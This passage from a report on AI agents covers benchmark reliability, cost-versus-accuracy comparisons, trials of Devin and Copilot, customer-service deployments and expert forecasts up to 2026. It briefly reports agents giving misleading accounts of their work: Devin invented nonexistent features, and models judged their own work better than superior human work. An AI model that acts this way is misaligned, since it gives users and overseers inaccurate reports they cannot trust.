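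Other comparisons are just as mixed. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% with a plain command-line scaffold and 50.7% with OpenAI's own. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product beat METR's default scaffolds. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B with three scaffolds on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. With each scaffold, the model solved 8 to 13 questions that it had missed on its own, but missed 18 to 36 that it had got right. When developers tested a 2024 model with a single scaffold, its score might therefore have understated its ability by a lot or hardly at all.

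Limits on steps or spending also lower scores, because a run that reaches the limit usually fails even if the agent was on course to succeed. In the AlphaDiana study, 13% of one scaffold's wrong attempts on a set of hard questions showed signs of hitting such a limit, while none of another scaffold's did. A bigger budget does not always raise scores, though. The leaderboard team found that setting a model to reason more left its accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

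Broken tasks and faulty grading also lowered some scores. The checklist paper reports that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 OSWorld tasks that use the Chrome browser, which lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. On CORE-Bench, a manual check found that the grader had rejected eight correct answers and that a ninth task had become impossible. Fixing these faults raised Claude's score from 78% to 95%. Across three of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed, though these obstacles won't have caused all of those failures.

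CORE-Bench's designers had not noticed the strict grading earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when they built the test. A little algebra shows why weak agents rarely expose this fault. Let s be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, r the share of correct results that the checker rejects, and a the share of wrong results that it accepts. The published score is then

m = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

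If a test's checker rejects 20% of correct results and accepts no failures, an agent that completes 95% of tasks scores 76%, a loss of 19 points. An agent that completes 25% scores 20%, a loss of only five. If the checker instead accepts 10% of failures and rejects no correct results, the stronger agent gains half a point and the weaker one gains 7.5. The agents of 2024 failed most tasks on many of these tests, so lenient checkers are a bigger worry for that year's scores than strict ones.

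### Accuracy and cost together

By early 2024, researchers had built elaborate coding agents that topped the HumanEval leaderboard. Reflexion wrote down what had gone wrong and then tried again, LATS searched a tree of possible solutions, and LDB traced the program as it ran to find the fault. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with much simpler methods that the agents' developers had not tried.

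The simplest method, called retry, ran GPT-4's program on the example tests given with each problem and asked for another program if it failed, up to five times in total. Warming did the same but gradually raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied. Escalation started with a small, cheap model and moved to a more expensive one whenever the program failed. The table gives averages over five runs, and its last column divides the cost by the number of problems solved.

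| Agent | Accuracy | Cost for 164 problems | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | 0.2 cents |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 | 1.3 cents |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | 1.6 cents |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 2.7 cents |
| LDB, GPT-4 throughout | 93.3% | $6.36 | 4.2 cents |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 | 93 cents |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved about eight fewer problems, so it is the worse choice for this work at any budget. Judged on accuracy alone, it would have looked like a good agent a few points behind the leader.

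The choice between warming and escalation is closer. Warming solved about 13 more problems than escalation for an extra $2.18, or roughly 16 cents for each additional solution. It is the better choice only if a solved problem is worth more than that to the user.

The training data of newer models might have included the HumanEval problems, so the experiment was repeated with model versions from June 2023. Warming scored 90.6% and cost $3.88, while LATS scored 83.5% and cost $360.

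These results show that developers had credited complex agent designs with gains that a few retries could match. But HumanEval's problems are short and come with example tests, which suits retrying unusually well. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection might help on harder work such as SWE-bench.

A benchmark can also mislead buyers about cost. NovelQA consists of questions about whole novels, and GPT-4 got about 68% right whether it was given the entire novel or only passages found by a search. Using the entire novel cost about twice as much on the benchmark, where all the questions about a novel are submitted at once. But a real reader asks one question at a time, so the model would have to process the novel again for each question, which would cost more than 20 times as much as searching.

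The leaderboard team found that paying more was still a poor strategy in 2025. On eight of its nine benchmarks, a cheaper run did at least as well as the most expensive one. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. An agent that declines to make a booking and one that pays with the wrong credit card both score zero, and the team saw agents use the wrong card.

### A few points on 165 tasks

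Even a test without faults contains only a sample of the possible tasks, so an agent's score may differ from its true success rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard way to estimate this uncertainty. If an agent passes a share s of n tasks, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is s ± 1.96 standard errors. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true success rate about 95% of the time.

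The leaderboard's version of GAIA has 165 questions. Suppose agent A answers 66 of them correctly, or 40.0%, which is close to the best GAIA scores of late 2024. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/165), or 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from 32.5% to 47.5%. Agent B answers 73 correctly, or 44.2%, with a standard error of 3.9 points, and takes the top place. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(3.8² + 3.9²), or about 5.4 points. The 95% interval for B's 4.2-point lead runs from −6.4 to +14.9, so A may well be the better agent.

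Miller recommends comparing the two agents question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for B's lead narrows to between −3.3 and +11.8 points. That still includes zero, and B would need to lead by about 7.5 points, or 13 questions, to exclude it.

Running each question several times reduces the luck in the agent's answers but not the luck in which questions the test includes. In Miller's example, where the agent's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. For an agent scoring 50% on 165 questions, that would narrow the interval from ±7.6 points to ±4.4. Few developers repeated their runs. On the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, 47 of the 49 entries come from a single run.

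On smaller tests, the usual formula gives intervals that are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a score is 0% or 100%, because the interval then has zero width. GPT-4 with plugins got none of GAIA's 75 hardest questions right, so the formula puts its true success rate at exactly 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0% to 4.9%.

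### Which conclusions about 2024 survive

Large differences between agents' scores are more reliable than small ones. If a checker's error rates, r and a, are the same for two agents, the formula for m implies that their published scores differ by (1 − r − a) times the true difference. Checker errors then shrink the gap but don't reverse it, unless r and a add up to more than 100%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at most 22% on OSWorld, while people scored 72%. Even if every part of OSWorld had understated Claude's ability by 28 points, as the Chrome tasks did for a later agent, its corrected score would have been 50%, still well below the human score.

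Contamination especially weakens claims of progress, because a newer model is more likely to have been trained on the test questions. It can't explain all of the progress, since o1-preview also solved more than a third of the block puzzles that researchers had newly disguised by replacing words with random strings.

Agents' rankings within a test are broadly stable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used part of each of eight benchmarks to predict agents' results on the whole benchmark. When the predictions had to carry over to an unfamiliar scaffold, the best method still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but the share of the variation in scores that it could explain fell from 90% to 65%. Stable rankings don't show that a test measures the right thing.

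Close rankings are less reliable. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished results to find how much of a test must be run to predict reliably which of two agents will finish ahead. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, 15% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and on SWE-bench Lite even 95% left too many pairs undecided. If the last few tasks can decide which agent is ahead, a slightly different set of tasks could also change the order. Grading errors can change rankings too. The checklist paper reports that 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified were wrong because the benchmark's tests had accepted faulty fixes.

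Absolute scores are the least trustworthy, because they depend on the scaffold, the budget, the checker and the choice of tasks. For example, the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified was 49%, 38% or roughly 25%, depending on the set-up and on whether tests or maintainers judged the fixes. None of these figures measures the share of programming work that Claude could do.

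## How useful were agents in real work?

The best evidence of how useful agents were comes from people who tried AI on work they needed done, though most of the AI they used in 2024 was not an agent. Programmers benefited from assistants that suggested code, but when two companies tried the autonomous coding agent Devin on 30 of their own tasks, it fully succeeded at four. On a set of freelance projects, the best agent in October 2025 completed 2.5% at least as well as a professional had, and the best model in November 2026 completed 41%.

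### Assistants, workflows and agents

Reports about AI at work often count agents together with workflows and assistants. An assistant makes suggestions for a person to accept or ignore, as GitHub Copilot does when it proposes the next few lines of code. A workflow follows steps in a fixed sequence, such as classifying a customer's email, looking up the order and drafting a reply, whereas an agent chooses its own steps.

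The difference affects how soon someone catches a mistake. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion in seconds, and a developer can put a check between two steps of a workflow. An agent may work for another hour based on a mistake before anyone checks.

### What the surveys of 2024 counted

In the largest survey of programmers, the *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 62% of about 61,000 respondents said they used AI tools in their development work, up from 44% a year earlier. "AI tools" could mean anything from autocomplete to a chatbot in another window. Of the people who used them, 82% used them to write code and 68% to search for answers, but only 13% to commit and review code and under 5% to deploy and monitor software. Only 43% trusted the tools' accuracy, and 45% of professionals rated them bad or very bad at complex tasks.

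These respondents were not a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it.

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched conversations with Anthropic's Claude, mostly from around the end of 2024, to a US government list of job tasks. About 37% of the conversations involved computing and mathematical work. In 57%, people worked with the model, for example by learning from it or refining a draft, and in 43% they handed the task over. But even these were mostly chats, and the user still had to act on the answer.

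Official surveys of businesses gave much lower figures. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of firms that had done so rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. Eurostat found that 13.5% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2024. Both surveys include older technology such as speech recognition, and both count a firm once whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. The results are therefore compatible with the 62% figure for programmers, who were unusually early users.

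None of these figures shows how many people used agents. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of respondents used agents at work and another 37% used only AI that was not autonomous. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share using agents had reached 59% by April 2026. The two groups of respondents may have differed, since only 1,100 people answered the later survey and the share who used no AI and had no plans to use agents also rose, from 14% to 21%. Even in 2026, 63% rarely or never let an agent run without supervision.

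### A month with Devin

Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. The company said it had given Devin real jobs from the freelance site Upwork and that Devin could do them. Devin's SWE-bench score was high for the time, but few people outside the company could try Devin until December.

The research company Answer.AI spent a month using Devin for its own work. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, list every task they recorded:

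| Kind of work | Tasks | Succeeded | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating something new | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin succeeded at the first task, which was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services and guided the user through the menus needed to grant access. The job took about an hour but only a few minutes of the user's time. Devin also succeeded when Whitaker used his phone to ask for a program that tracks the positions of planets.

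Later tasks often took days. The team asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway does not allow. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that did not exist. On another task, a team member worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, then gave up and wrote the feature themselves in about 90 minutes. Devin also produced a colour theme for a web page. The theme seemed to work until someone tried to change it and found that the colours came from the default theme.

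The team could not predict which tasks would succeed, so they had to inspect everything. This may have mattered more than the number of failures. Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself. The team had fewer of these problems with tools such as Cursor, a code editor with AI features, because the programmer could correct the model after each step.

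Three successes in twenty tasks give only a rough success rate, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 5% to 36%. The tasks may have been harder than average for Devin, since at least three of the five changes to existing projects involved nbdev, an unusual tool for writing software in notebooks. Still, an agent that can work only with common tools is less useful than a general software engineer.

A second trial had a similar result. *Testing Devin* (2024), a post by an engineer at Liquid AI, describes giving Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application. Devin completed only the simplest task fully and one other partly, at a total cost of $212. In its own 2025 review, Cognition rated Devin as senior at understanding code but "junior at execution", and said it did best on tasks with clear requirements and results that someone could check.

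### Customer service

Companies had an obvious reason to try AI in customer service, where staff answer many similar questions. The best-documented gain came from an assistant for those staff, who still sent every reply themselves. It raised the productivity of people answering customer chats by 14%, according to a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond cited in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025).

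The payments company Klarna let an AI system built with OpenAI talk directly to customers. In February 2024, Klarna announced that the system had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff, with similar customer satisfaction. Customers' problems took less than two minutes to resolve, compared with 11 before.

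This was not a controlled comparison, so the system's conversations may have been shorter because it handled the simple requests and people received the rest, even if it was no better at the work. Klarna also did not publish enough detail to show how far the model chose its own steps.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality. The company kept its AI but began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer reversal that August, when it withdrew 45 job cuts it had linked to a new voice bot. The staff union had said calls were increasing, and the bank admitted it had misjudged its need for staff.

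These outcomes fit agents' uneven reliability on τ-bench. The number of conversations an AI system handles doesn't show whether a company chose the right ones to give it.

### Did AI make programmers faster?

#### The Copilot experiments

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a mid-2022 test of Copilot on 95 freelance programmers. They all had to write the same small web server in JavaScript, and they earned more if they finished sooner. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). These averages leave out the 25 people who did not finish. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

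The task suited a language model very well because web servers of this kind are common in public code, the programmers started from an almost empty project, and they could see the 12 tests their program had to pass.

Cui and colleagues studied developers doing their ordinary work. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams before the rest. Many did not take up the offer, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Using the random assignment, the researchers estimated that developers who did use Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week because of it.

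The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* also reports that results varied among the companies. The researchers counted pull requests, so developers who split their work into smaller pieces would have appeared more productive. At Microsoft, newer and more junior staff gained the most. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* reports the same pattern among customer-service staff.

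#### METR's trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of counting pull requests by defining each task before deciding whether the developer could use AI. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the tools were close to those available at the end of 2024. METR, which ran the trial, paid the developers $150 an hour.

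After an adjustment for task difficulty, the developers' average time was 19% longer with AI allowed than without it (interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of almost 40%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the model's work and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. Some said the model lacked information about their project's unwritten rules. Inexperience with Cursor is a less likely explanation for the slowdown, because developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount.

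#### The 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results but calls them unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

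AI would have saved the most time on those tasks, so the results probably understate the benefit. The lower pay of $50 an hour may also have deterred people. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken.

| Experiment | People | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | 56% less time |
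| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,867 company developers | 26% more tasks completed |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | 19% more time |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

#### Why the results differ

These experiments measured different people doing different work, so their results don't contradict one another. Someone who knows a project well has less time to save. Suppose an AI tool could make the simple change that took METR's maintainer five minutes and its contractor 93, but needed 20 minutes of prompting and checking. The same tool would save the contractor 73 minutes and slow the maintainer down by 15.

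The table therefore can't show a trend in the tools. Only the two METR trials come close to a fair comparison. The estimate for the returning developers went from 19% more time to 18% less, but the confidence interval for the second estimate includes no effect, and the developers had chosen their tasks differently the second time. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up more by early 2026, partly on the basis of conversations with them, but given the first trial, developers' own impressions are weak evidence of time saved.

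AI companies have made larger claims. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

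### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an agent could do a whole paid project by itself, whereas productivity experiments measure a person working with AI. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on Upwork and covered fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Half had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The agent received the client's brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the professional's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

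Manus, the best agent in October 2025, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 2.1% and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The projects Manus passed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it did worse on the more expensive ones. The researchers did not test the agents of 2024, but those would probably have done poorly too, given how few projects the newer agents passed.

The failures were often obvious. About 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files, and some had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other cases, a house's appearance changed from one picture to the next. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

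The index emphasises design and audiovisual work, where agents could not easily check their output. It also leaves out jobs that require talking to the client or working with colleagues, as TheAgentCompany's tasks did, so a perfect score would not mean that AI could do all remote work.

Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, about 16 times the best result 13 months earlier. Anthropic's other leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. Agents' performance on paid work was catching up with their test scores, which had risen earlier, but was still far behind. The best OSWorld score was about 61% three months before the first Remote Labor Index results, and about 90% by August 2026.

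To measure how much of the gap remained, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

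This is compatible with the 41.3%, since a client buying a $200 project and a research institute judging its own staff's work set different standards. An average of 82% can also mean that every piece of work lacks something important. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them decide when their work is good enough to hand in.

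## What did experts conclude at the time, and did their forecasts hold?

At the end of 2024, most experts agreed that AI systems could do small and medium-sized software tasks but not projects lasting several days. This was true in 2024, but it stopped being true for clearly specified software within about a year. Forecasters came close on most of the benchmark scores they predicted for the end of 2025, but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their predictions of the length of tasks that agents could complete by the end of 2026 began to look too low within weeks.

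### What most experts agreed on

The fullest expert judgement of the time is the *International AI Safety Report*. Its contributors finished writing on 5 December 2024 and published it in January 2025. They listed six things that most experts thought general-purpose AI could do:

- help programmers and carry out small to medium-sized software tasks
- create images that are hard to tell from photographs
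- converse fluently in many languages
- find and summarise information from many sources
- work with text, video and speech together
- solve textbook mathematics and science problems up to graduate level

Most experts also agreed that it could not perform useful robotic tasks such as housework, consistently avoid false statements, or carry out long projects alone, such as several days of programming or research.

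Experts judged that agents mostly succeeded at tasks of low or medium complexity and failed when a task needed many steps. In one evaluation they cited, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 40% of 77 tasks, about the same as people who had 30 minutes for each. In another, on open-ended AI research problems, agents beat expert engineers when both had two hours or less, but the engineers won when both had eight. The first result fits METR's later estimate of a 39-minute time horizon for o1. The second result is more favorable to the agents, probably because the scoring gave credit for partial improvements, which suits an agent that works fast and then gets stuck.

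The experts overestimated how well AI could forecast. They cited a study in which an AI system's accuracy rivalled that of expert forecasters, but the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead in other tests that year.

OpenAI announced o3 too late for the main text of the International AI Safety Report, so its chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note. He called o3's result on abstract reasoning puzzles a breakthrough that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He thought that using more computation on each problem might overcome earlier limits. He also took the scores as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and he was right about the pace.

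### The "could not" list two years later

The experts attributed the weakness at housework to a shortage of training data for robot movements, which usually comes from running physical robots and is hard to collect on a large scale. They expected new methods of learning from video to ease this shortage soon. In their 2026 review, Zhu and Cai cover agents that work with robots, but they doubt whether agents finish their jobs, which is reason enough to leave housework on the list.

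The SimpleQA Verified results showed that models still often made false statements in late 2025. This problem will be hard to eliminate, because a model would have to be right, or admit that it doesn't know, almost every time.

The item on long projects became outdated fastest. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, describes the change in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and a web browser, which would take one person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect.

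Long research projects remained much harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) found that the later Mythos 5.2 did substantially better on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

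Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested research judgement more directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. So by late 2026, multi-day programming with clear requirements no longer belonged on the list, but multi-week research still did.

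### The dispute over what was missing

The experts disagreed about whether existing methods could produce AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The *International AI Safety Report* gives arguments on both sides without saying who held them.

The case for scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computation, rests on evidence that more compute makes a model predictably better at guessing the next word. This pattern had held while training compute grew at least a millionfold. Scale had also overcome many earlier weaknesses, such as GPT-1's inability to write a coherent paragraph. But researchers can't predict from this improvement when a particular skill will appear. Critics argued that models relied partly on memorised patterns and lacked common sense and an understanding of cause and effect, which more computation might not supply.

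Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, were especially confident in existing methods. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bricken argued that even if AI progress stalled, companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years, because the work is valuable and data on each task is easy to collect.

Using more compute at inference time, which Bengio emphasised in his note, offered another way to improve performance if larger training runs began to bring smaller gains, though it made each answer more expensive.

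Dwarkesh Patel thought the main thing models lacked was the ability to learn on the job. In June 2025 he gave even odds that they would do this as well as people by 2032. If progress stopped, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. He also doubted that computer use would improve quickly, because training is slow when an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Computer use also has no training data equivalent to the internet's text.

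A forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research, agreed with much of this but expected AI to be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028. He thought that once AI could do the programming, research would speed up and solve the problem years sooner.

Later evidence does not settle the dispute. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He also reported that progress was somewhat faster than before, but with no very large jump. This is evidence against the hope that scale alone would bring a sudden leap, though not against steady gains from scale. Models that reason before they answer have improved enormously, as Bengio's note suggested they might.

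Patel's doubts about computer use have held up so far. Douglas and Bricken expected that by the end of 2026 an agent could do someone's taxes, from chasing invoices to filing the form. Patel gave a 50% chance that one could do this for a small business by 2028. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 still finished fewer than half of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which is far from the reliability people would need to trust an agent with a tax return.

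### Smooth trends and sudden jumps

METR's data invite a simple forecast. If the time horizon is h₀ now and doubles every d months, then after m months it will be

h = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

In January 2026 the longest reported horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. If it doubles every seven months, the average since 2019, it would reach about 16 hours a year later, or about 39 hours if it doubles every four months, which is closer to the recent rate. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which past models one includes when estimating the doubling time.

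The doubling time is fairly robust to errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

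Goel rejects this way of forecasting because he expects each capability to jump when researchers work out how to train it. If so, the size of one benchmark gain is little help in predicting when the next will come, since nobody knows when researchers will find the next method.

A long stall in a capability, followed by a leap after a new training method, would support Goel's view. Scores on single benchmarks have jumped suddenly, as they did on FrontierMath when OpenAI announced o3. The trend view would gain support if a doubling time calculated from one period's models predicted the next period's, but its record on this test is mixed. The time horizon has kept growing exponentially, although *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that growth was about threefold a year before 2024 and has been tenfold since. It also predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up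 a sizeable share of computing budgets, a change that a fixed doubling time would not capture.

Both descriptions can be true. METR's tasks draw on many skills, so a breakthrough in one may extend the overall time horizon only a little, while scores on a mathematics test can jump. If so, the trend is the better way to predict the length of software tasks agents will complete next year. Goel's approach is better for research judgement, where there is little sign of a trend yet.

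### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The best record of what people expected at the end of 2024 is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). They were an optimistic group about the speed of progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

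| | At the time of the survey | After o3's announcement | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

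On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. The result comes from only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. They also underestimated scores on OSWorld, but that comparison is not quite fair to them because the result comes from a repaired version of the tasks and an agent that made ten attempts at each one.

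The forecasters predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, and that score may have been almost impossible to reach. Together, all the models that Epoch AI had run solved only 87% of the tasks, and OpenAI later found that many of the tasks were faulty. *AI 2027* made an even more aggressive forecast. A commenter on tdo's (2025) *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that the best score in the summer of 2025 was about 75%, below the 85% in the scenario.

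Timing partly explains the FrontierMath forecast, since many people answered after o3's leap. Cotra answered a week before it and came third in the survey, although she reports in a later Planned Obsolescence post that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

Respondents' largest error was underestimating how much people would pay for AI. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but even from the correct one, about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth at the upper end of many respondents' assumptions would have produced only $19.2 billion. They also overestimated how much AI would worry people. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

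The forecasters did no better than chance on OpenAI's own risk ratings. They gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for model autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

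AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, naively, the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030, the group's median forecast, because the group was about right on benchmarks. The survey gives little support for that inference, since respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it sooner.

Earlier forecasters had been much too cautious. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level by the deadline, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

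### Forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. That range almost matches the two extrapolations above. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

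A larger panel made a similar mistake. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the 80% horizon made between 20 April and 11 May, when it stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the 80% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

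Cotra was also too cautious about mathematics. She predicted that by the end of 2026 AI probably still would not be able to write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

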